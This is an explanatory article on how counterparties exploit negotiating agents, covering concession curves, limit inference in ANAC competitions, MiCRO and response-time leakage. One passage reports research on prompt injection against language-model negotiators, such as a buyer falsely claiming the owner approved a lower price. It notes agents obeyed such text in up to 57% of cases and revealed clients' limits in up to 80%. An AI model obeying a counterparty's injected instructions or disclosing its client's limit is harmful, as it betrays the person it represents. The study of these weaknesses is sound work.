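# How AI negotiation agents are exploited by the parties they bargain with

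## What a negotiating agent does and what it means to exploit one

A negotiating agent is a program that bargains over a price or a contract on behalf of a person or a firm. Engineers have built such programs since the 1990s. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes agents designed around a British Telecom process, in which one department's software negotiated with another's over the time and quality of a network design. Many newer agents run on large language models and negotiate in ordinary prose. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long classified-ads market for the company's San Francisco staff, copies of its model Claude bargained for both buyers and sellers.

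An agent's counterparty is the person or program it bargains with. Every agent has some method for deciding what to offer and when to concede, and a counterparty who knows or works out that method can sometimes use it to get a better price. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose agents deal with other firms' agents, lists this among the ways such dealings fail. It calls the failure "policy exploitation", in which one agent finds a flaw in the other and builds a strategy around it.

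### One sale, two limits

Suppose an agent is selling a used bicycle for an owner who would rather keep it than take less than 60, and a buyer is willing to pay up to 90. The worst price each party would accept rather than walk away is called its reservation price, or limit. The gap between the two limits, 30, is the surplus, which a deal divides. At a price of 75, each side gains 15. At 62, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 28, and both are still better off than with no deal. Neither side knows the other's limit, so neither can tell how good a price it is getting.

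A party's limit usually comes from what it can do if the talks fail. Negotiation textbooks call this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and the primer in *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark for language models, defines it as the most valuable option outside the talks. If somebody else has already offered the seller 70, the seller's limit is 70 and only 20 is left to divide. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) points out that an agent with a good fallback can hold out for more, because it loses little if the talks fail.

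Most of the research assumes alternating offers, in which one side names a price and the other accepts it, names a different one or ends the talks. There is normally a deadline, and if the two sides haven't agreed by then, neither gets anything. The rules strongly affect who gets the better deal. If the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a seller whose only instruction is "never sell below 60" will sell for exactly 60, which leaves the whole surplus to the buyer. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses this case in a proof, where the best proposal to an agent that accepts any deal that does not leave it worse off is a price at that agent's limit.

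### How an agent gives ground

With more rounds to play, the agent needs a rule for moving from its opening price towards its limit. The standard one is the concession curve, which goes back to Faratin and colleagues. For a seller, in its simplest form:

offer(t) = opening − (opening − limit) × t^(1/β)

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and β sets the shape of the price curve. When β is 1, the price falls steadily. When β is above 1, the seller drops its price early, and researchers call it a Conceder. When β is below 1, the seller keeps its price high until near the deadline, a strategy called Boulware. If the bicycle seller opens at 100, its asking prices are as follows:

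| Share of time passed | Late conceder (β = 0.5) | Steady conceder (β = 1) | Early conceder (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 97.50 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 80 | 71.70 |
| 0.75 | 77.50 | 70 | 65.40 |
| 0.90 | 67.60 | 64 | 62.10 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The agent uses a second rule to decide when to accept. In the model of Faratin and colleagues, the agent accepts an incoming offer if it is worth more than the counter-offer it was about to send. A steady seller halfway through would therefore turn down 78 and take 81.

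The formula is still in use. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) applies the buyer's version to freight brokers, who bargain with trucking firms over thousands of loads a day. For each load, the agent sets β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the target rate. With a 1% gap, β is 3 and the agent settles quickly, while with a 10% gap, β is 0.3 and the agent barely changes its offer until the end.

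Faratin and colleagues also described agents that copy the other side's concessions instead of basing their own on time, and recommended them as protection against exploitation. These agents protect against a buyer who refuses to move, but less well against one who opens low. If the seller starts at 100 and matches the buyer's concessions one for one, the two meet halfway between their opening prices, which is 75 if the buyer opens at 50 but 65 if the buyer opens at 30.

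### What shows from the other side of the table

Agents that follow a formula of this kind are rule-based. A counterparty sees what they offer, when they offer it and what they accept, but not β or the limit. Unless the designer has added randomness, these agents make the same offer whenever the situation is the same, so a counterparty that deals with one repeatedly can learn most of how it behaves.

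Some rule-based agents adjust to whoever they face, using an opponent model, which is an estimate of the other side's preferences, limit or strategy based on its behaviour. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) reports that such models typically estimate which offers the opponent would accept, how its bids will change and when its deadline falls, since the deadline shows whether stalling will work. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a tournament agent that sorts opponents by how they concede. Near the end of the talks, it lowers its demands only for opponents that have held firm. The designers meant this as a defence against stubborn opponents, but a counterparty that knew the rule would have good reason to appear stubborn.

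Learning agents get their strategy from experience. If training stops before deployment, the counterparty faces a fixed strategy, much as it would with a formula, though a learned strategy is harder to write down. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, the counterparty has more to observe and can use its current offers to influence the agent's later behavior.

Language-model agents also negotiate in words. They give reasons, answer questions and sometimes reveal more than they should. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models as delegates for consumers in disputes over refunds and bills and in private sales. The agents told the counterparty their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. However, the prices that language-model agents offer can be harder to predict than a formula's, because a model may answer the same message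 differently each time.

### Best response and exploitability

Go back to the steady seller, and suppose first that the buyer bargains in the same style, opening at 50 and rising steadily towards 90. The two prices meet at 75 after five eighths of the time, and the buyer gains 15. Now suppose the buyer knows the seller's curve. If waiting costs nothing, the buyer should turn down everything until the deadline and then pay 60, for a gain of 30. That is the best response: the strategy that earns a party the most against a given strategy of the other side. By tailoring its play the buyer has gained an extra 15, and this extra is the seller's exploitability:

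exploitability = counterparty's gain from its best response − counterparty's gain from ordinary play

Both terms hold the agent's strategy fixed. The measured advantage also depends on what counts as ordinary play. A buyer who concedes late (β = 0.5) from the same opening would pay about 71 even without knowing the curve, which reduces the advantage of knowing it from 15 to 11.

The same buyer would also pay 60 to the late and early conceders, since all three curves end at the limit. Their shapes start to matter once a deal loses value with delay. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) derives the best round to accept an offer from a clock-driven agent that starts by demanding everything and ends by giving everything away, when the value of a deal is multiplied by d each round. The best round is −1/(β ln d), or the deadline if that comes sooner. With twenty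 rounds and a loss of 10% per round (d = 0.9), it is about round 5 for an early conceder (β = 2), round 9 or 10 for a steady one (β = 1) and round 19 for a late one (β = 0.5).

Chang then trained neural networks against agents of this type without giving them the formula. When delay did not reduce the payoff, the network that made offers learned to make ones the agent would refuse until late in the game, and it collected more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. It still settled slightly too early, and against an agent that conceded at a steady rate, talks ended on average at round 15 of 20. Chang attributes this to caution, because a network that missed the deadline got a penalty instead of a deal. A human buyer who holds out for concessions also risks missing the deadline and losing the deal.

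Game theorists define exploitability a little differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures how far an agent's result against its worst-case opponent falls short of what perfect play would guarantee. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages the most each player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. This average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain that way.

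The first definition suits two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose if the talks fail. The bicycle seller's worst opponent refuses every price, and even a well-designed seller gets nothing from that opponent. A more useful measure for bargaining is how much a counterparty seeking its own profit can earn.

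Two findings from Timbers and colleagues still apply to negotiation. First, once one side's strategy is fixed, finding the best response to it is an ordinary optimisation problem that standard learning methods can tackle. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used the same approach against an agent that plays liar's poker, a bluffing game, and found that a small network was enough. Second, results against ordinary opponents can hide a weakness. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, a near-optimal player beat one trained agent by 0.72 a game, while an opponent trained against that agent won about 2.2 a game, averaged over the two seats.

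A counterparty with a good opponent model may still fail to find the best response. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language-model negotiators formed a view of what their partners wanted but tended to use it to accommodate them, without asking for anything in return. Exploitability measures the most a counterparty could gain, and an agent's actual losses may be well below that.

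### A smaller share, or a loss

A seller who lets the bicycle go for 62 has lost most of the surplus, but one who lets it go for 55 has made a loss-making deal, which leaves a party worse off than walking away. The two outcomes are easy to confuse, partly because many negotiation tests report an average score, in which good deals can hide a few bad losses.

Liu uses two separate measures. One records any deal below the client's limit as a breach of loyalty, and the other scores each deal from 0, at the limit, to 1, at the best terms a loyal agent could have reached. A simple scripted agent that bargained carefully averaged 0.70 on the second measure, but its score fell to 0.00 when Liu added a sentence to its messages stating its limit. Every deal then landed exactly on the limit, so none counted as a breach. Another scripted agent, which accepted the first offer, made a loss-making deal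 in 99% of scenarios. The drop to zero is an upper estimate of the harm from disclosing a limit, because Liu's scripted counterparty always offers the disclosed limit and then refuses to move, which current language models often fail to do.

The two harms also call for different remedies. An agent that follows the concession curve cannot sell below 60, because the formula never produces a lower price, but a patient buyer can still capture the entire surplus. A language-model agent's limit is often just a sentence in its instructions, and the model may miss it or be persuaded to drop it.

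An owner can spot a loss-making deal by comparing the price with their limit, but may never notice a poor share of the surplus because they don't know what the buyer would have paid. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that among the 69 employees in Project Deal, those with stronger models got better prices and those with weaker ones did not notice. The experiment did not test tactics tailored to a known agent, but losses from such tactics would be just as hard to see.

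### Published, predictable, or open to persuasion

People who call an agent's strategy "known" may mean that it is published, that it can be predicted from the agent's behaviour, or even that the right message will change it. A strategy can have any one of these properties without the others.

Publication means that the agent's code or rule is available to read. This does not necessarily put the agent at a disadvantage. If a seller announces a price of 75 and will not lower it, the buyer knows the seller's whole strategy but still can't buy for less than 75. Being predictable can even help a seller who can credibly commit to a price. A published rule also doesn't always reveal the numbers that go into it. Anyone can read the freight formula, but a trucking firm does not know the broker's target rate for a particular load.

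A buyer can predict an agent from its conduct without seeing its code. One who has watched the steady seller's price go from 100 to 90 to 80 in the first half of the talks can guess that it will reach 60 at the deadline. Prediction is easier still if the general formula is published. A buyer who knows the formula and the deadline needs only two offers after the opening to work out both β and the limit, provided the seller adds no noise. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, describes the dilemma this creates for designers. Owners want an agent whose behaviour they can foresee, but the same quality "can be disastrous towards the opponent".

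Openness to persuasion is a different weakness, because the counterparty changes the agent's strategy instead of predicting it. The crudest method is prompt injection, in which the counterparty sends text meant to be treated as an instruction by the agent's model. For example, a buyer might write that the owner has just approved a sale at 55. To measure the effect of words alone, Liu had the counterparty try several verbal tactics while keeping its pattern of price concessions the same. Injected instructions would have had no effect on a formula whose only inputs are prices, but agents obeyed them in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one, depending on the model.

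A defence against one of these weaknesses may therefore do nothing against another. Keeping the code secret does little to protect a seller if the buyer can work out its curve from its offers, and adding random noise to the offers will not stop an injected instruction.

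## Reading an agent's limit from its concessions: the 2024 Automated Negotiation League

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held annually since 2010, made this kind of inference the task in one of its 2024 events, the Automated Negotiation League. Teams, mostly from universities, submit bargaining programs, and the organisers play them against one another and rank them by average score. In the League, the organisers gave each agent the other side's exact preferences and withheld only that side's limit.

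Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023), two agents take turns making offers from a fixed list of possible deals. In the simplest scenario they split a pie, and the list has between 10 and 100,000 possible splits. Each deal has a utility for each agent, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the deal is for that agent, and both agents know both numbers. If they reach no deal by the deadline, or one of them walks away, each gets a private fallback value, which serves as its limit.

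This made the problem easier than in most contract talks. When two firms bargain over price, delivery date and warranty together, neither can be sure how much the other concedes by moving the delivery date. The 2024 agents could measure every concession exactly. But although they met the same opponents repeatedly, they could not store anything between meetings, so each agent had to work out its opponent's limit from the offers in a single negotiation.

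Twenty-one teams entered, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*. The organisers ranked them in two categories. Individual advantage measures how well an agent did for itself. Nash optimality measures how close its deals came to the point where the product of the two sides' gains is largest. In the bicycle sale that product is (price − 60) × (90 − price), which peaks at 75, the even split. ANAC (2024) lists ten finalists, and these are five of them, with the approach each one took:

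| Agent | Rank (individual) | Individual advantage | Nash optimality | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shochan | 1 | 0.4051 | 0.8847 | Adapts to the opponent and the type of scenario |
| UOAgent | 2 | 0.4038 | 0.8668 | Purely time-based |
| AgentRenting2024 | 3 | 0.3939 | 0.8654 | Estimates the limit with neural networks |
| NayesianNice (scored as Nayesian2) | 7 | 0.3328 | 0.8782 | Estimates the limit by Bayesian learning |
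| CARCAgent | 8 | 0.3130 | 0.8809 | Estimates the limit by curve fitting and linear regression |

Shochan won both categories. CARCAgent came second for Nash optimality but eighth for individual advantage. Estimating the limit was not enough to win, though the rankings do not distinguish the quality of an agent's estimate from how well the agent used it.

### Why most agents waited

Most of the agents waited until the last moment to act. Aydoğan and colleagues point out that the rules did not penalise this, because a deal was worth the same in the final round as in the first. Most teams went further and built agents that made no concessions, either in what they offered or in what they accepted.

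ANAC's 2011 contest did reduce the value of later deals in some scenarios, and different agents did well in those. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) gives the scores for a scenario about buying a laptop, in which a deal at the deadline kept 42% of its value. HardHeaded, a stubborn agent that won the contest overall, scored 0.669 there. IAMhaggler2011 had the best score, 0.750. It predicted how its opponent would concede and chose the time and size of its own concessions accordingly. The laptop scenario was also small, with 27 possible deals, and the two sides' interests were mostly compatible, so the loss of value over time may not explain the whole gap.

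Shochan, the 2024 winner, sometimes conceded before the final moment. In scenarios where its concessions brought the opponent a larger benefit, it lowered its demands gradually and looked for common ground earlier.

### From two price drops to the limit

Suppose a seller opens at 100. A fifth of the way through the talks (t = 0.2) its price has dropped by 1.6, and at t = 0.4 it has dropped by 6.4. If the seller follows the standard concession curve, the drop at any time is

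drop(t) = (opening − limit) × t^k

where k is 1/β. Between the two observations the time doubled and the drop quadrupled. Since 2^k = 4, k must be 2. Putting the first observation back into the formula gives 1.6 = (opening − limit) × 0.04, so the full drop will be 40 and the seller's limit is 60.

As with the steady seller, a buyer with a limit of 90 gains 30 by waiting and paying 60, instead of the 15 it would get by meeting the seller at 75. If the seller's own price reaches 60 before the deadline, the buyer can just wait, without calculating anything. The calculation matters when the buyer has to make the last offer, because it must then name the lowest price the seller will accept.

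With more than two offers to go on, the buyer can use regression. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

log(drop) = log(opening − limit) + k × log(t)

An ordinary linear regression then gives k as the slope and the full drop from the intercept, and small irregularities in the offers tend to average out. Bayesian learning starts from a range of possible limits and, as offers arrive, gives more weight to the limits that fit them. A neural network can learn to estimate limits from offers through many practice negotiations, without anyone specifying a curve.

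The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the seller quotes only whole numbers, the two drops become 2 and 6, the ratio falls from 4 to 3, and the estimated limit rises from 60 to about 74. Later offers are more reliable because rounding matters less when the drops are large. A drop of 6 at t = 0.4 and one of 26 at t = 0.8 give an estimate of about 58. A buyer who waits therefore gets a better estimate as well as a lower price.

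But if the buyer offers 58 in the last round, the seller refuses and the buyer loses its entire gain of 30. An offer of 63 would have reduced that gain by only 3. A careful buyer therefore adds a margin to its estimate, and a larger one when it is less sure. This is one reason designers have tried hiding the limit with random noise.

The same curve reappeared in the 2025 league, where an agent bargained with several others in turn and did not know their preferences. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) names RUFL, from a team led by Garrett Seo at Rutgers University, as one of two joint winners. *Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025), the slides announcing the results, includes the team's own account of its method. RUFL assumes that every opponent follows the time-based curve of Faratin and colleagues. It rejects all offers, keeps proposing deals that suit itself,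 and records what each incoming offer would be worth to it. As the opponent concedes, those values rise. RUFL fits a curve to them to estimate how fast the opponent concedes and the most it will ever give. At the last step, RUFL proposes a deal worth that much to itself.

By 2026 the organisers had made resistance to such methods part of the contest. Under the rules ANL announced, each agent received a share of an extra point on top of its score for the deal. The two sides split that point according to who better misled the other's opponent model. The organisers announced the winners on 20 August 2026, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026).

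### Playing for the last round

When both sides know which round is the last, they can work out what will happen in that round and reason back to the present. Game theorists call this backward induction, and the negotiating agent BINGO uses it.

In the bicycle sale, suppose the buyer makes the final offer and knows that the seller's limit is 60. The seller must take that offer or leave without a deal, so the buyer can offer 60 or slightly more. One round earlier, when the seller has its last chance to propose a price, the buyer expects to gain 30 by refusing, so it will refuse anything above 60. The same holds in every earlier round. The buyer gets nearly the whole surplus because it moves last.

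Moving last is less of an advantage when delay reduces the gains from a deal. Suppose each round of delay reduces both sides' gains by 10%, and the seller knows the buyer's limit too. In the second-to-last round, the buyer will now accept a gain of 27, because a gain of 30 one round later is worth only 27. The seller can therefore ask for 63 and keep 3. By the same reasoning, the seller can keep about 5.4 two rounds earlier. With enough rounds left, moving last is worth much less.

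In the 2024 league, delay carried no penalty, but neither side knew the other's limit, so a final offer risked refusal. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 90 knows only that the seller's limit lies between 50 and 80, with every value equally likely. An offer of p succeeds with probability (p − 50)/30 and, if accepted, earns the buyer 90 − p. The buyer's expected gain is highest at an offer of 70, which a third of such sellers would refuse. A seller with a limit of 60 would accept it, leaving the buyer a gain of 20. If the buyer had worked out that limit, it could have offered 61 and gained 29.

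UOAgent missed first place by only 0.0013, even though its price depended only on the clock, which the evidence above suggests should have made it do badly. One possible reason is that a time-based curve can hide the seller's limit until very late. With β at 0.1, a seller going from 100 to 60 has dropped its price by only 4 cents at the halfway point. If it quotes whole numbers, the buyer sees no movement for the first 64% of the time. The league's deadlines varied between 10 and 10,000 rounds, and in a ten-round negotiation that leaves the buyer two or three informative offers before it has to decide. A designer can also end the curve above the limit. If a seller with a limit of 60 never asks for less than 70, the buyer can infer the 70 from its offers but not the 60.

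The league's scoring method may matter just as much. UOAgent's score is an average over opponents built to face every entrant, and the ban on memory kept them from carrying anything they learned about UOAgent from one negotiation to the next. The league therefore did not measure how exploitable UOAgent is. Its second place is good evidence that these opponents took little from it, but a counterparty with its source code, which ANAC publishes after each contest, might take much more.

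Entrants do learn from published code. In ANAC's other 2024 event, a simulated supply chain, they could read the programs and reports from earlier years, and every finalist beat the previous year's winner. But Aydoğan and colleagues found it curious that the winners of both the event's tracks ignored their opponents' behaviour and concentrated on managing their own stock and avoiding penalties.

### When both sides wait

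An agent gains by waiting because the other side gives in. If both wait, with the seller at 100 and the buyer at 50 until the last round, one of them must accept a bad price or both get nothing.

The 2011 contest offers the clearest record of this. Eighteen teams entered, eight reached the final, and each negotiation lasted at most three minutes. HardHeaded won with an average score of 0.749, just ahead of Gahboninho on 0.740. Baarslag and colleagues ran each finalist against two simple opponents and scored its concessions from 0, for an agent that never moved, to 1, for one that gave the opponent everything it wanted. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, HardHeaded scored 0.041, the lowest of the eight. In general, the less an agent conceded to this opponent, the more it earned.

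The other test opponent, Hardliner, repeated its own favourite deal throughout. Three standard time-based agents all scored 1 against it, whether they conceded early, steadily or late, as did a finalist of similar design. Baarslag and colleagues describe these agents as "fully exploited" by an opponent that never concedes. Hardliner did not need to model its opponents or know their concession curves.

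HardHeaded did poorly against agents like itself. In a scenario about cutting electricity use, with 390,625 possible deals and sharply opposed interests, two copies of HardHeaded never reached a deal, and both scored zero. Averaged over all eight scenarios, HardHeaded scored 0.576 against itself and 0.913 against the accommodating IAMhaggler2011, which scored 0.611 in those negotiations. The official ranking left out games between copies of the same agent, so these results didn't count against HardHeaded, which won the title.

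Baarslag and colleagues compare the electricity scenario to the hawk–dove game, in which aggression works against a meek opponent but is ruinous against another aggressor. They found only one mix of eight agents in which none would gain by switching to another finalist's strategy. It had seven copies of Gahboninho and one of HardHeaded. The HardHeaded agent came first in that group, but any Gahboninho that switched to its strategy would have done worse. How much a stubborn counterparty can take therefore depends on how many others are also stubborn.

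Gahboninho did well because it first tested its opponents by making small concessions and watching how they responded. If the opponent conceded or seemed to be adapting, Gahboninho conceded almost nothing from then on. If the opponent was tougher than Gahboninho, Gahboninho conceded more to avoid ending with no deal. It had the highest score in the 2011 qualifying round and came second in the final, which had fewer weak opponents to exploit. A counterparty that recognised Gahboninho would do best to act tough from the start.

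Curve fitting is limited for the same reason. RUFL keeps its own demands high until the last step, so if two copies negotiated, each would have almost no concessions to fit a curve to and would make its final proposal knowing little about the other's limit. RUFL's method depends on opponents that concede over time, and its shared first place suggests that the 2025 league still had plenty of them.

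ChargingBoul, which missed first place in the 2022 league by 0.001, was built to handle opponents that wait to concede. That year each pair of agents met 50 times in a row and could store information from earlier meetings. After every meeting, ChargingBoul splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half and counts the different offers in each. If the later half has more, it discards the earlier half and repeats the test on what is left. If an opponent passes the test five times, ChargingBoul classes it as a late conceder, because most of its new offers came at the very end.

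At the next meeting, ChargingBoul concedes just as late. If there is still no deal with about 3% of the time left, it lowers the minimum utility it will propose from 0.5 to 0.3. It may also return to the opponent's best offer so far, if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to ChargingBoul and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. This prevents many of the failures that occur when two patient agents meet.

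The agent makes no such concession to an opponent that never changes its offer. *ChargingBoul* argues that a hardliner does well only by exploiting agents that give in, so a failed negotiation lowers the hardliner's tournament average more than ChargingBoul's. That reasoning is sound for a tournament, but someone selling a single bicycle gains nothing by lowering a buyer's average. The rule also counts different offers without checking whether they are better, so a counterparty could repeat one offer for most of a meeting and then send many trivial variations in the last moments. ChargingBoul would class it as a late conceder and demand less from it next time.

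It is unclear how much of ChargingBoul's success came from reading its opponents. After another team fixed a bug in its own agent, the organisers reran the 2022 tournament unofficially, and ChargingBoul came first with a score of 0.742. It also came first in a version with every agent's learning switched off. In a later test against a different set of agents, it finished tenth.

### Conceding only in reply: MiCRO

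An agent can avoid both the readable curve and the last-minute gamble by ignoring the clock. MiCRO, which stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, does this with no opponent model, no machine learning and no settings to tune. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe how it works:

1. Before the talks, MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. For a bicycle seller dealing in whole numbers, the list runs 100, 99, 98 and so on.
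2. On each turn it compares the number of different offers it has made with the number it has received. If it has not made more than it has received, it proposes the next deal on the list.
3. If it has made more, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random. It also does this when the next deal on the list would be worse than its limit.
4. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the lowest deal it is currently willing to propose.

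The seller opens at 100, say, and the buyer offers 50. The seller goes down to 99. As long as the buyer repeats 50, the seller keeps offering 99 or 100, even up to the deadline. If the buyer goes up to 51, the seller comes down to 98. A buyer who waits gets no further concessions, and there is no curve of concessions over time from which to work out the seller's limit.

MiCRO finished ninth of 19 in the 2022 contest and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that if every agent played MiCRO, none could do better by switching to another submitted strategy. By this test, MiCRO was the best entry. This is compatible with its ninth place, because ranking by average score rewards agents for taking a lot from weak opponents, which MiCRO does nothing special to achieve, while the later test measures whether any other entry could take advantage of MiCRO.

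A strategy nobody submitted might still exploit MiCRO. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues cite a proof that MiCRO is optimal under conditions that usually hold in ANAC, but only among a class of strategies they call "consistent". The rule as they state it counts every different offer, whether or not it improves on earlier ones. A buyer who knew this could open at 50 and then offer 49, 48, 47 and so on, and each new offer would bring the seller's price down by 1. After forty offers, the last at 11, the seller would be asking 60. The buyer could then accept, having conceded nothing. A seller could prevent this by counting only offers that beat the buyer's previous best.

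With more than two parties, even an honest version of the rule can go wrong. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered a variant that concedes whenever it has made no more new offers than its most active opponent. If two such agents negotiate with a third that refuses to move, they keep answering each other's concessions and may eventually propose a deal that is excellent for the third party and poor for both of them. Matching the average number of new offers has a similar flaw. The researchers therefore chose a version that waits for the least active party, and it outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 contests.

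De Jonge, who devised MiCRO, took its success against far more elaborate agents as a sign that ANAC's usual test scenarios may be too simple to reward good opponent modelling. The 2011 results also suggest this. In six of that year's eight scenarios, the worst finalist earned at least 80% of what the best one did, and Baarslag and colleagues observed that most teams had submitted small, cooperative scenarios, which favour agents that concede little. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues present MiCRO as a minimum standard against which designers should compare any new strategy they test on ANAC's scenarios, but do not recommend it for real negotiations.

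## What response times reveal and what speed is worth

The tournament agents gave away their limits through their offers. A counterparty can also learn from an agent's response time, the delay between receiving an offer and answering it, even when the answer is a bare refusal. When waiting causes losses, speed also gives bargaining power, because the side that answers faster loses less by refusing.

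### What a slow refusal gives away

Suppose the bicycle seller asks for 75 and the buyer refuses, hoping for a lower price. A buyer with a limit of 90 has passed up a gain of 15, while a buyer with a limit of 77 has passed up only 2. Refusing is harder for the buyer with the higher limit, so it usually takes a person longer. A seller who timed the refusal could guess whether the buyer's limit was high or low, and offer a slow buyer a smaller discount.

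Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested this with a simple game. The seller held a voucher that was worthless to the seller. Its value to the buyer was a random whole number from 0 to 100 that only the buyer knew. The seller named a price. If the buyer refused, the seller named a second price, but a deal at this stage was worth 20% less to both sides.

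Their prediction came from a standard model in psychology, in which a person gathers evidence for and against an option until one side has enough. A buyer quickly rejects a price far above the voucher's value. When the price is tempting but the buyer hopes for a better one, the evidence is more evenly balanced and the decision takes longer.

Buyers behaved this way in every version of the game. On average, they refused a price of 40 faster when the voucher was worth 50 to them than when it was worth 60. But they accepted faster the more they stood to gain.

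Whether sellers used this information depended on whether they noticed it. In one experiment, the researchers showed 66 sellers each buyer's response time in writing, and 57 of them tended to ask slower buyers for a higher second price. After a refusal, they earned 14.1 points on average, compared with 11.6 for sellers who had not seen the times.

In the other experiment, with 90 participants, sellers saw a message as soon as the buyer had decided and had to judge the delay for themselves. Sellers who played this version first made little use of the timing, but those who had already played with the times hidden did use it, perhaps because the change in the instructions drew their attention to it. The latter group opened at 45.6 on average, compared with 38.9 for sellers who could not see the times at that stage, and earned 13.7 points after a refusal, compared with 10.7. Buyers earned 18.4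 points instead of 21.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

The extra profit was not consistent. In a follow-up task in the same experiment, people set second prices for buyers who had no reason to disguise their timing. Sellers who saw the response times charged slower buyers more, but earned only 11.3 points, compared with 11.2 for sellers who didn't see them. The sellers who saw the times seem to have set all their prices too low.

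Buyers also adapted in the second half of that experiment, answering faster when sellers could see their timing. The faster answers only partly hid how much they had to gain. Hurrying also makes a person more likely to accept a bad price or refuse a good one, because they have less time to think.

Konovalov and Krajbich calculated how much a seller could gain in theory from knowing how quickly buyers respond. Without that information, the seller should open at 45 and expect a profit of 22.5 points a game. If buyers never disguise their timing and the seller knows this, the seller should open at 62.5, drop to about 31 after a fast refusal, and expect 31.25 points, or 39% more. If buyers do disguise their timing, those who would gain from the first price answer as fast as everyone else and refuse it about 46% of the time. The seller's expected profit then falls back to about 22.5 points.

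### From seconds to hours

These decisions took a few seconds in a laboratory. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025) found the same pattern on eBay, where both buyers and sellers took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. The study compared existing eBay records with an experiment on the site, and the results were nearly identical, which suggests that the size of an offer causes the delay.

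The link was only half as strong for rejections as for acceptances. That makes it less useful to a counterparty, who can make another offer only after a rejection. Buyers were less likely to make another offer to a seller who had been slow to reject the last one, even though a slow rejection suggests that the seller was tempted. A program that logged reply times could instead concentrate on the slow sellers.

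*The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining*, by Chen, Zhao and Thonemann, reports a laboratory study in which retailers proposed wholesale prices over several rounds to suppliers whose production costs were private. When retailers could see how long suppliers took to answer, they opened with lower proposals and agreed on lower prices. Retailers' profits rose by more than suppliers' profits fell.

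All of these experiments used people. An agent that follows a concession curve does the same short calculation whatever its limit is, so its response time should reveal very little. But if it passed offers close to its limit to its owner for approval, those replies might take an hour while all the others took milliseconds, and a counterparty would soon see which offers were near the limit.

Language-model agents are less predictable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so longer reasoning delays the reply. If a model reasons longer about offers close to its limit, a counterparty could infer from the delay that an offer is close. None of these studies tested whether models do this, and the human results are weak evidence that they do. An experimenter could test it by sending a model the same offer, changing only the limit in its instructions, and timing the replies. Server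 load and message length also affect the delay, so the test would need many repetitions.

### What speed is worth when waiting is costly

Speed can also affect the price directly, even when the two sides know each other's limits. The standard way to show this is the alternating-offers model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982, in which two such parties divide a surplus of 1 with no deadline.

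Suppose either party can accept an offer at once, but party 1 needs D1 seconds to make a counteroffer and party 2 needs D2. A deal loses value at a rate r per second, so a deal made t seconds from now is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same deal made now. Let x be party 1's share when party 1 makes the offer, and y be party 1's share when party 2 makes it.

1. If party 2 refuses, it can propose a deal D2 seconds later and keep 1 − y. Party 1 therefore has to offer it only what that later deal is worth now: 1 − x = e^(−rD2) × (1 − y).
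2. By the same reasoning, party 2 has to offer party 1 only y = e^(−rD1) × x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − e^(−rD2)) / (1 − e^(−r(D1 + D2))).
4. When z is small, 1 − e^(−z) is almost equal to z. As the delays shrink, r therefore cancels out, and party 1's share tends to D2 / (D1 + D2).

If party 1 needs 1 second to make a counteroffer and party 2 needs 9, party 1 gets 9/10 of the surplus. In the bicycle sale, a seller who is faster by that ratio would get 27 of the 30 and sell at 87. The buyer has more reason to accept an offer because the surplus shrinks for nine seconds when the buyer refuses, but for only one second when the seller does.

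Who makes the opening offer matters little as long as the delays are short. If a deal loses 0.1% of its value per second, the fast party gets 90.0% of the surplus whichever side opens. If the deal loses about 10% per second, the fast party gets 94% when it opens and 85% when the other side does.

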